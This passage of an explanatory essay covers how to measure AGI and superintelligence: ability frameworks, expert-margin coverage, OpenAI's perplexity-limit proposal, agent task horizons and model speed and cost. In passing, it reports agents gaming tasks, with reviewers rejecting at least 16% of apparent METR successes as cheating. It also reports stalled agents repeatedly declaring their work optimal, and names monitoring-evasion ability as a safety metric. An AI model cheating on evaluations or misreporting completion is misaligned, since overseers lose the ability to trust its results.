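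Genewein and colleagues nonetheless use this theory, which they call Universal AI, as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence. The theory shows that "more intelligent" can have an exact meaning well beyond the human range. But no person, company or language model has a known Legg-Hutter score, so nobody can use the formula to determine whether a particular system is a superintelligence.

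### Ten domains of human ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from tests that people already take. It uses a well-educated adult as its standard and takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition, which psychologists built from a century of test results. Statisticians looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and treated each group as a sign of one underlying ability.

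The framework has ten domains worth 10% each, divided into narrower abilities with their own points, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. It lists tasks that anyone can give a model by hand and has no fixed question set for developers to train on.

| Domain, 10 points each | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
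| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for long-term memory storage come from tasks that people find easy, such as recalling the name of someone they met yesterday or an address mentioned earlier in the day. GPT-5 also scored zero for avoiding made-up facts, which is worth four of the ten points for memory retrieval. In reasoning, it earned full marks for deduction and planning but failed a card-sorting test that requires working out a hidden rule from feedback of "right" or "wrong".

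Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website in August 2026, so the leading systems of late 2026 have no published score. They would surely do better than GPT-5 in several domains, but their scores for long-term storage are harder to predict. An agent that saves notes to a file could probably pass some of those questions by looking up how to do a job, without having learned to do it.

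The equal weights are debatable. They give the memory domain, which includes tasks such as remembering a shopping list, as much influence as all of mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to reward breadth, which suits a definition of general intelligence.

The bigger problem for measuring superintelligence is that the framework's scores have a ceiling. GPT-5 already gets full marks in mathematics, and a system that proved a famous open conjecture would get the same score. The framework can therefore show that a system falls short of an educated adult, but it can't show how far a system exceeds one. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure human-level AI, so they deliberately left out the combined skills of all educated people.

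### Margins over expert groups

Measuring superintelligence requires a scale that extends above the human score. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) sorts tasks into families, sets a pass mark for each, and measures generality by the share of families in which a system passes. The same method works for superintelligence if passing requires clearly outperforming groups of experts.

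Each family then needs a margin. One convenient unit is the standard deviation of the expert groups' scores, which measures how much the scores vary. A margin of 0 means that the system does as well as the average expert group. If the groups' scores follow a bell curve, a system with a margin of 2 does better than about 98% of the groups, and one with a margin of −1 does worse than about 84%.

Suppose researchers test a system on five families and find margins of 5 in mathematics, 4 in programming, 3 in translation, 2.5 in legal research and −1 in running a year-long project. If the pass mark is 2, the average margin of 2.7 suggests a superintelligence, but the system passes in only four of the five families, so its coverage is 80%. Raising the mathematics margin from 5 to 10 would increase the average to 3.7, but coverage would stay at 80% because the system would still run a year-long project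 worse than most expert groups do.

Definitions that say "virtually all tasks" are about coverage, so the average is the wrong number to quote. But coverage depends on how the tester divides tasks into families, even when the system stays the same. If the tester merges mathematics and project work into one family, that family's average margin is exactly 2, which just passes, and coverage rises to 100%. If the tester instead splits project work into five families and the system fails them all, coverage falls to 44%. Anyone who uses this method should publish the families before testing and report the worst margin along with the coverage.

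Chojecki also deals with lopsided systems through the overall index, which multiplies the scores on ten axes, such as planning, memory and tool use, and takes the tenth root if all have equal weight. A zero on any axis makes this kind of average, called a geometric mean, zero. If Hendrycks and colleagues combined their domains this way, GPT-5 would fall from 57% to zero because of its memory score. That seems too harsh for describing a useful product, but reasonable for deciding whether a system could replace a person entirely, since someone who forgot everything overnight could not do most jobs unaided.

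Chojecki's requirements for full AGI are stricter than an exam in other respects. The system must deliver finished work at a cost competitive with expert teams, find and adopt new tools by itself, and keep most of its performance without human repairs as websites and software libraries change. However, the default pass mark for generality is 0.90, which appears to let a system fall short in some families, while the written description requires parity with professionals in all of them.

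The main difficulty is getting the human scores, because estimating how much expert groups differ would require many groups to attempt the same long tasks. A single year-long project with twenty teams of ten experts would take 200 years of expert labour. Tests of this kind will probably stay limited to tasks lasting hours or days, which leaves out much of the work that people form large organisations to do.

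### Why the profile is uneven

Researchers call an uneven profile such as GPT-5's "jagged". GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for remembering what happened yesterday, a combination that would suggest brain damage in a person. People have strengths and weaknesses too, but those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do fairly well on others, so an employer can learn something about a candidate's general ability from a short exam. A short exam is much weaker evidence of a model's general ability.

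Training explains much of this. Developers can give a model millions of mathematics and programming problems because a computer can easily check the answers, but nobody can produce millions of scored examples of running a hospital for five years. Other weaknesses come from the model's design. A model whose weights stay fixed in use will have trouble with any task that requires months of accumulated learning, however much mathematics it is trained on.

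### What the systems of late 2026 can do

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues presented it in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% with tools for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026. Tools may account for some of the increase, but it would still be large after any plausible adjustment for them.

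Almost any expert would do badly on this exam outside their own field, so a score of 74.2% puts the model far above individual experts in breadth. But a committee of the experts who wrote the questions would get nearly everything right, because they already knew the answers. An exam with an answer key can therefore test whether a system knows more than each expert, but not whether it knows more than all of them together.

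Open problems avoid this limitation. In November 2026, mathematicians working with AI produced a proof of one such problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which is a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it without AI since 1859, far longer than the ten years that Genewein and colleagues allow human experts in their imaginary contest.

Genewein and colleagues list other results from 2026, including a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. AI systems also translated Bun, a 500,000-line software project, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In the Linux kernel, they found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws that would let an ordinary user take control of a computer, and drafted repairs for them.

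All of these results are in mathematics or software. They are evidence of large margins in a few families, possibly over every human group, but they provide little evidence about coverage. A typical user may also get weaker results, since Genewein and colleagues describe such achievements as possible only with a great deal of money and compute.

Evidence about weaknesses is thinner and older. The detailed ten-domain scores stop at GPT-5, and much has changed since 2025. The clearest continuing weakness is learning from experience. Still, showing that any current system outperforms expert groups at virtually everything would require very strong performance on long, poorly specified work in medicine, management, politics and many other fields, and nobody has published evidence of that.

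### Who says AGI has arrived

The standard in OpenAI's charter concerns results across most economically valuable work. In principle, one could check the company's claims for GPT-6 Astra against that standard by going through a list of occupations.

In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that the language models of the time already qualified as AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains that Agüera y Arcas regards language as an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it opens the way to all the others. This isn't true of people, who can lose their speech to brain damage and still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that models have no such clean division between language and reasoning. Present-day systems easily meet a definition of AGI this broad.

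Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness denies that the AI systems of 2026 qualify as superintelligent. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn more from less reading, whereas current models need most of the internet and a lot of compute. Because this standard is about efficiency, a system could prove every open conjecture in mathematics and still fail it. The standard is therefore scientifically interesting but a poor guide to how AI will affect the world.

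Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser in September that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later is hard to describe that way, though one proof in one field doesn't show how creative the systems are elsewhere. Goertzel's concession that Astra is faster also matters, because some definitions allow a system to become superintelligent through speed.

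| Standard | Do late-2026 systems meet it? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone | yes | models attempt almost any task put in words |
| Most economically valuable work | disputed | which work counts, and how much help is allowed |
| Median person, most cognitive tasks | probably, for short tasks | the weight given to learning over weeks or months |
| Educated adult in all ten domains | not shown | no published score since GPT-5's 57% |
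| Top experts in every field, and able to learn new ones | no | fixed weights, and gaps outside checkable work |
| Large expert groups, virtually all tasks | no | large margins in a few families, low known coverage |

The third row is a judgement that the DeepMind team might not share. Genewein and colleagues write that AGI may come into reach "within the next decade or less", though their standard for it is only the performance of the median person on most tasks. On tasks that take an afternoon at a computer, such as summarising a report, writing a small program or answering a medical question, the median person very probably no longer does better than the best models.

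### OpenAI's proposal for a limit

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI's post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

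In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too dismissive of a company offering to follow rules that would also bind its competitors, but the clause about human abilities is open to this criticism. If people become more capable by using AI, every better model raises the limit for the next one.

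OpenAI suggests perplexity as the common measure and calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most AI methods draw on an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, so perplexity resembles the Legg-Hutter score, which uses the length of the shortest program (K), though perplexity, unlike K, can be computed.

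Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, which Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and under 0.8 for the newest models. Perplexity is never below 1, so these figures must be its logarithm, which engineers call the loss.

Perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, so it misses most of the recent improvement in AI models. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the published figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The models improved enormously in that time, mostly because of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. Perplexity also depends on how each company divides text into tokens and which text it uses for the test,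 so two companies' figures may not be comparable.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), calling loss an excellent research tool but finding three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets them out with Kaplan's figures. First, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a combined capability measure, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model before the stronger one. Second, developers could change their training to raise the loss without weakening the model. Third, they would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour.

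Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that GPT-4o had roughly the same loss as o3 but a capability score of only 127, 22 points below o3. By comparison, GPT-4.5, with its better pretraining, scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o.

Kaplan's objections are about comparing models with each other. Another problem with OpenAI's proposal is that perplexity isn't useful for comparing models with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models of the time. By this measure, AI passed human level years ago, when it could barely do arithmetic. Eliezer Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score on OpenAI's graph. A company could therefore agree to stop at 0.75 without knowing whether a model at 0.76 could run a research institute.

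Setting a limit relative to people requires measuring how far a system outperforms groups of people, after all training is complete and with the tools and number of copies that the company plans to use. Kaplan's alternatives partly meet this need by tracking overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are more useful for safety than any general score because they concern abilities that could make a system hard to control.

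A limit also needs a different summary of the margins, because preventing a dangerous superintelligence means restricting its highest margins in dangerous skills, whereas a claim to have built a superintelligence depends on its lowest margins being high. If the companies had agreed on a maximum average margin of 3, the system with margins of 5, 4, 3, 2.5 and −1 would comply, with an average of 2.7, even if its margin of 5 were in breaking into computer networks.

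## How much does it matter that an AI system does not tire?

People who say that an AI system never tires may mean that it can work at all hours, or that its work does not get worse as it goes on. AI systems can already work at all hours, which gives them about four times the working time of a full-time employee. It is much less clear that their work stays as good throughout a long task, because models do worse on long tasks than on short ones for reasons other than tiredness.

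### Working all hours

A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them. An AI system that runs without a break therefore has about 4.4 times as many working hours. If a person and an AI system start the same 40-hour job at 9 a.m. on Monday and work at the same speed, the AI system finishes at 1 a.m. on Wednesday and the person finishes on Friday afternoon.

Employers already get round-the-clock work from people by using shifts. A hospital that needs one nurse on a ward at all times has to employ at least four or five. For work that people can easily hand over, an AI system's tirelessness saves money but doesn't make anything new possible. It matters more when a job depends on one person's grasp of a problem, such as finding the error in a long proof, because a colleague who takes over must first learn what the previous person already knows.

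The factor of 4.4 is an upper limit because an agent that needs a manager's approval at midnight, for example, may have to wait until morning. The gain is also one-off, since a system that already runs all year has no more hours to add. Any further gain has to come from running the system faster or running several copies of it.

### What tiredness costs people

People's attention starts to slip well before the end of a working day. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and press a key whenever it made a rare double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in the second.

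The evidence on long shifts is more mixed. In *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units*, Landrigan and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned junior doctors to a traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, or to one with shorter shifts and fewer weekly hours. Doctors on the traditional schedule made 36% more serious errors (136 per 1,000 patient-days, against 100). But their larger 2020 trial found more errors on the shorter shifts, 97 against 79. Doctors on those shifts had more patients each, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this.

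A loss of about a third is small compared with a factor of 4.4 in hours, though in intensive care the errors matter more than the hours. A model that checks X-rays one at a time, each in a new context, avoids this loss because it reads the ten-thousandth image with the same weights as the first.

### Why a model can get worse without tiring

Sotala listed freedom from boredom and fatigue among the advantages of digital minds. Language models have this advantage, since ordinary use leaves their weights unchanged. During a long task, however, their context fills up with earlier steps, tool output and any mistakes they have made. They then have more text to search for the facts they need, and they may build on an early error as if it were correct.

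Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested whether the length of a task affects how accurately a model performs steps it can already do. Each task was a chain of simple arithmetic. The model started with a number, multiplied it by the first entry in one list, added the first entry in another, and repeated this with the next entries. Zhao ran 100 chains eight times each at two lengths, 24 and 48 steps, with the first 24 steps identical. The model, Qwen3-8B, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48.

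Unlike a tired person, who does worse late in a job, this model did worse on the first half of a job because the job was longer. In a follow-up experiment, Zhao traced most of the loss to the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger loss when Zhao compared 48 steps with 96, and the lists explained about half of it. Both are small models doing artificial sums, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for a leading model writing software.

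Long-running agents can also stall. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, describe a run of CORAL, a system whose agents each keep one long session. The task was to speed up a program for a graphics chip. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the run continued to a billion. In 98% of the final 1,500 sessions, the agents used no tools. They kept declaring their solutions optimal, and restarting them did not help, because CORAL reloaded the conversation in which they had decided to stop. The likely cause was old text in the context, which a developer can delete, although the same behavior in a person would look like burnout.

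Zhang and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues, who compared coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens with repeated independent attempts. The long sessions improved faster at first but later fell behind, so several shorter sessions could achieve more than one long session with the same total number of tokens.

### A half-life for AI agents

Success rates would fall on longer tasks even if an agent's work stayed equally good throughout, because a longer task offers more chances to fail. The philosopher Toby Ord made this into a simple model. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, and counts the minutes by how long a person would need. The chance of success is then

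success = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that has a 50% chance of doing Monday's work correctly has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

| Task length, in human working time | h = 10 hours | h = 40 hours | h = 100 hours |
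|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| 8 hours (a day) | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| 40 hours (a week) | 6% | 50% | 76% |
| 160 hours (a month) | 0.002% | 6% | 33% |

If an AI system's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, rises from 10 to 100 hours, it becomes about twelve times as likely to complete a task that takes a 40-hour working week. This is a larger gain than it would get from working nights and weekends.

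Ord fitted the model to data from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and it matched them about as well as METR's own curve. One explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, where failing any one ruins the whole, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. But the model was too optimistic about reliability: it implies that an agent can succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, while METR found that these tasks had to be only a sixth to a quarter as long.

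People's success also fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. About half of METR's human testers succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half. The predicted success rate for twelve-hour tasks would then be 0.4%, but more than 20% succeeded. Perhaps people are better at noticing and repairing their mistakes, but Ord pointed out that mixing testers of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

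Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a new analysis by Gus Hamilton that lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. Hamilton's version amounts to replacing t/h in the formula with (t/h)^k, where a k below 1 means failure becomes less likely as the work goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI agents and come to 0.37 for people. For an agent with a half-life of 10 hours, lowering k from 1 to 0.6 raises the chance of success on a forty-hour task from 6% to 20%, but reduces it on a one-hour task from 93% to 84%.

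Zhao showed that such a curve can't establish that failure becomes less likely within a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the rest, and its failure rate never changes during a task. Its overall success rate is 75% on one-hour tasks, 47% on ten-hour tasks, and 38% on forty-hour tasks. The curve flattens only because the two kinds of task are mixed, though it looks as if the failure rate is falling. Real tasks seem to be mixed in this way. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its half-life, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

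Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. When Zhao used METR's repeated runs, none of the main estimates clearly showed a falling failure rate, and those for several leading models suggested a rising one. This conclusion depends on the first steps of a long task being no harder than they would be as a separate short task, which was not true of the chains of sums.

The half-life formula therefore remains a useful rule of thumb for tasks near the half-life, but it is a poor guide when an agent must be very reliable. Ord notes that the longest task an agent can complete with 99% reliability differs by a factor of 20 between Hamilton's curve and METR's, and that the data don't favour either curve.

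### The latest measured task lengths

METR calls the half-life a 50% time horizon. The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because separate copies could do them all. An AI system can work on such problems all year without declining, provided each one gets a new context. Work such as debugging a complex system is harder to sustain, because each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

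*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for the model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite had few tasks long enough to test the model. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

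METR published new results in November that included much longer tasks, and in the post's title it described the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the working week is a 50% horizon, the middle column of the table applies, with 87% success on a day's work and 6% on a month's. At that rate of doubling, the half-life would reach 100 hours about five months later.

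The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error is quite possible, because METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its earlier suite and estimated the rest. Cheating is another problem, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of over eight hours in that suite.

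The same proportional increase in task length isn't always equally hard for AI systems either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three-minute tasks to thirty-minute tasks is much easier for them than going from thirty minutes to five hours.

### Starting afresh

Sotala reports that Carl Shulman suggested keeping a simulated human brain productive by saving a copy while it is rested and replacing the tired version with that copy. Developers can do exactly this with a language model by starting a new copy with the original context. The new copy starts without the clutter that built up in the old copy's context, but also without anything the old copy learned during the task.

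Restarting also does little good by itself. Suppose an agent with a constant failure rate and a half-life of 10 hours has a 40-hour task. If the work is split equally among four new copies, each has a 50% chance of success, so the whole task succeeds only 6% of the time, the same as in a single run. If Hamilton is right that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on, splitting the work would be worse than a single run, which would succeed 20% of the time.

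The gain comes from checking the work between restarts. With a constant failure rate, an agent that attempts the whole task at once needs 16 attempts on average, or 640 hours of work. If someone checks each ten-hour part and has the agent repeat it until it is right, each part takes two attempts on average and the whole takes 80 hours. Zhao's experiment shows the same benefit on a small scale. When the model started at step 25 from the correct intermediate number, its error rate returned to that of a short task. But repeating a part doesn't help if the agent always gets it wrong.

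Written notes preserve some of what a restart would lose. Zhang and colleagues built a system in which ordinary software stores the best program so far and the test results, and each agent starts with a new context containing only its assignment, the current program and brief feedback. On a task that involved making a program run faster, the system used 68 million tokens to match the final average that the best competing system reached with 986 million. When the researchers let agents read the full record and one another's current programs, the final program took 1,336 processor cycles to run instead of 1,112. Adding more notes can therefore make results worse, because they fill the new context with the clutter that the restart removed.

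Short notes also have drawbacks. On four large software projects, the system was behind its best competitor after a quarter of the token budget and moved ahead only later. In one of the competing runs, an agent went back to an old note and used it to add a missing feature. It would not have made that improvement from a summary that left out the detail.

Every task in these experiments had an automatic score, so the software could always select which version to keep. Work that depends on judgement rarely has such a score. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agent can do that kind of work all night, but a person still has to decide which version is worth continuing.

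## How much faster than a person can an AI system think, and at what cost?

An AI system that works around the clock has about 4.4 times the working hours of a full-time employee, and running it faster can increase its advantage much more. The leading models of 2026 write roughly 15 to 40 times as fast as people speak, and one premium service writes about 225 times as fast. These figures are far below the ratios in the millions that some writers have suggested. Projects speed up less than the models do, because not all of the work is thinking.

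### Why clock speeds mislead

The largest ratios come from comparing brain cells with computer chips. In the passage of Bostrom's book that AI Impacts reprints, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz), while a modern processor runs at about two billion clock cycles a second (2 GHz), which is ten million times as fast. Yudkowsky and Soares make a more cautious comparison on their website, If Anyone Builds It. They suppose, without offering it as a prediction, that a chip needs a thousand transistor operations to match a single firing of a neuron, and calculate that an AI could still think 10,000 times faster than a person.

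A chip does very little in one clock cycle. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out that on Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used for AI, reading from the nearest cache (a small, fast memory on the chip) takes about 30 cycles, and reading from the next cache takes 200 to 350. A large model does billions of multiplications for each token, and it does them in layers that run in sequence, because each layer needs the results of the one before.

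A model that generates 100 tokens a second on a 2 GHz chip uses 20 million clock cycles per token. A person who speaks 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens a second, which gives any one neuron time to fire at most 60 times per token. The chip's clock is ten million times faster than a neuron's maximum firing rate, but the model's output is only 30 times faster than the person's speech, because the brain has billions of neurons working at once and needs far fewer steps.

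### Comparing output

Output rates allow a better comparison, and companies publish them. The speeds below come from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, Vercel's live-traffic measurements in *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*, and OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026).

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 53 | 16 |
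| DeepSeek V4 Pro, standard | 78 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast | 84 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast | about 132 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ultrafast | up to 750 | 225 |

This comparison is also rough, because people can't keep up their speaking pace when they have to work something out. An author who writes 2,000 words in an eight-hour day averages less than a tenth of a token per second, and a model writing 100 tokens a second is about a thousand times faster. But the author spent most of the day thinking without writing anything down, so output is a poor measure of how much the brain is doing. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in at least a billion.

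Models may, however, need many more tokens than a person needs words, because they do much of their reasoning by writing it out. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model that wrote about 60,000 tokens for each hard programming problem. A person would take five hours to say that much aloud, and at 100 tokens a second the model would write it in ten minutes, 30 times faster. Some of the problems came from contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants have five hours for three problems, or 100 minutes each. Compared with a contestant using that time, the model is ten times faster, but it solved only about a third of the problems on its first attempt.

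### What sets the speed

A language model normally generates tokens one at a time, since each depends on those before it. For every token, the chip multiplies numbers representing the text by the model's weights. Most chips keep the weights in separate memory, because there are far too many to fit beside the circuits that do the arithmetic. The chip has to move the weights to those circuits again for each token, and when it serves only one user, this takes longer than the arithmetic.

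Suppose a model has 100 GB of weights and the chip can read 8 TB a second. Reading all the weights once per token takes 12.5 milliseconds, so the model can generate at most 80 tokens a second, however quickly the chip can multiply. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the weights, each reads its share in about 1.6 milliseconds and the limit rises to 640 tokens a second.

The eight chips also have to exchange results. Cerebras (2026), a maker of AI chips, explains that the chips synchronise at the end of every layer of a divided model, and that each extra chip makes this step slower. If these exchanges add one millisecond per token, the eight chips produce about 390 tokens a second instead of 640. Even an unlimited number of chips could not exceed 1,000 tokens a second with that delay. In practice the delay grows with the number of chips, so beyond some point adding chips makes the model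 slower.

Developers have found ways to read fewer weights per token. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses a design called a mixture of experts, in which only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights are used for any one token. DeepSeek also offers an optional module for speculative decoding, in which a small, fast predictor guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them all in a single reading of its weights. If the model accepts three tokens per reading on average, it runs nearly three times as fast.

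Providers usually run models well below their top speed because serving many users together is much cheaper. A chip can read each weight once and use it to compute every user's next token. It must also read each user's stored context, which might take up 1 GB per user. With one user, the chip in the example reads 101 GB per token and generates 79 tokens a second. With 60 users, it reads 160 GB, which takes 20 milliseconds, so each user gets 50 tokens a second. The chip then generates 3,000 tokens a second in total, 38 times as many as with one user, while each user's speed falls by only about a third.

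According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, output costs 1.5 times as much when the input exceeds 272,000 tokens. This is probably partly because a very long context takes up memory and processing time that could serve other users.

### What speed costs

A provider can make a model faster for one customer by putting fewer users on each chip and dividing the model among more chips. The customer then pays for a larger share of the hardware. Willison (2026) reported in *Claude* that when Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed. A million output tokens cost $150 instead of $25.

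Speed soon became cheaper. By the middle of the year, Anthropic's *Fast mode* page listed fast output from Opus 4.8 at $50. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $80 in fast mode and $40 at standard speed, according to Anthropic, so 2.5 times the speed now costs twice as much. Both modes use the same weights, and Anthropic reports that the model's abilities do not change. Fast mode makes tokens appear faster but does not shorten the wait for the first one, so an agent that makes many short requests gains less.

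OpenAI sells the same model at a wide range of speeds, including discounts for customers who can wait. These are the prices for GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's *Flagship models*:

| Service | Price per million output tokens | Multiple of standard price |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | $20 | 0.5 |
| Background, within 8 hours | $24 | 0.6 |
| Background, within 2 hours | $28 | 0.7 |
| Standard | $40 | 1 |
| Fast | $80 | 2 |
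| Ultrafast, to the end of February 2027 | $120 | 3 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $240 | 6 |

Ultrafast output from the earlier GPT-6 Astra already costs six times the standard price. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that it runs at up to eight times the standard speed on ordinary Nvidia chips. The price rises by less than the speed, which is surprising because serving fewer users per chip should make each token much more expensive. Better software may explain part of this, but eight times is also the best case, and the price need not reflect the cost of providing the service.

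GPT-6 Astra's ultrafast mode costs six times as much as standard service for the same work and finishes it up to eight times as fast. Because it also produces more tokens per hour, an hour of ultrafast service could cost up to 48 times as much as an hour of standard service. In fast mode, an hour of continuous output costs about $30 at the speed Vercel measured. Paying for faster service is only worthwhile when delay is expensive. Anthropic recommends its own fast mode for live debugging and urgent deadlines, but not for long tasks that an agent does alone.

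### How far more compute can go

Genewein and colleagues list faster thinking among the advantages that grow with compute. They say that extra compute can speed up a sequence of steps (depth) or allow more steps at once (breadth), and that this is a major advantage over brains even if the returns diminish. The memory calculation supports their claim about depth only up to a point. A provider can speed up a model by removing other users and adding chips until communication between chips takes up most of the time. Further gains in speed then require different hardware or a different model.

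Cerebras has built such hardware by using a whole silicon wafer as one chip, whereas manufacturers normally cut a wafer into many. The Cerebras chip holds 44 GB of memory right beside its 900,000 processing cores and can read 21 petabytes a second from it, over 2,600 times as much as the chip in the example. GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so each wafer holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next.

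The service reaches 750 tokens a second, which OpenAI describes as up to 14 times standard speed. Memory that is thousands of times faster has made the model at most 14 times faster. At that speed, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds. Reading the weights would take only about a tenth of a millisecond even if the model filled 50 wafers, so arithmetic, communication and other delays must account for most of that time. Such hardware was also scarce in August, when OpenAI offered the service to a small group of customers and said it would expand access as capacity grew.

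A LessWrong forum post, *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML*, expresses doubt that current systems could think a thousand or a million times faster than people. But a thousand times the speed of speech is about 3,300 tokens a second, which no longer seems far-fetched because Cerebras already runs some open models at thousands of tokens a second.

A system a million times faster than a person would have 0.3 microseconds for each token, or 600 cycles of a 2 GHz clock. A model with 100 layers would have six cycles per layer, but a single read from the A100's nearest cache takes 30. Generating several tokens at once would help a little, but nothing resembling today's models and chips could come close to that speed.

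### One long attempt or many at once

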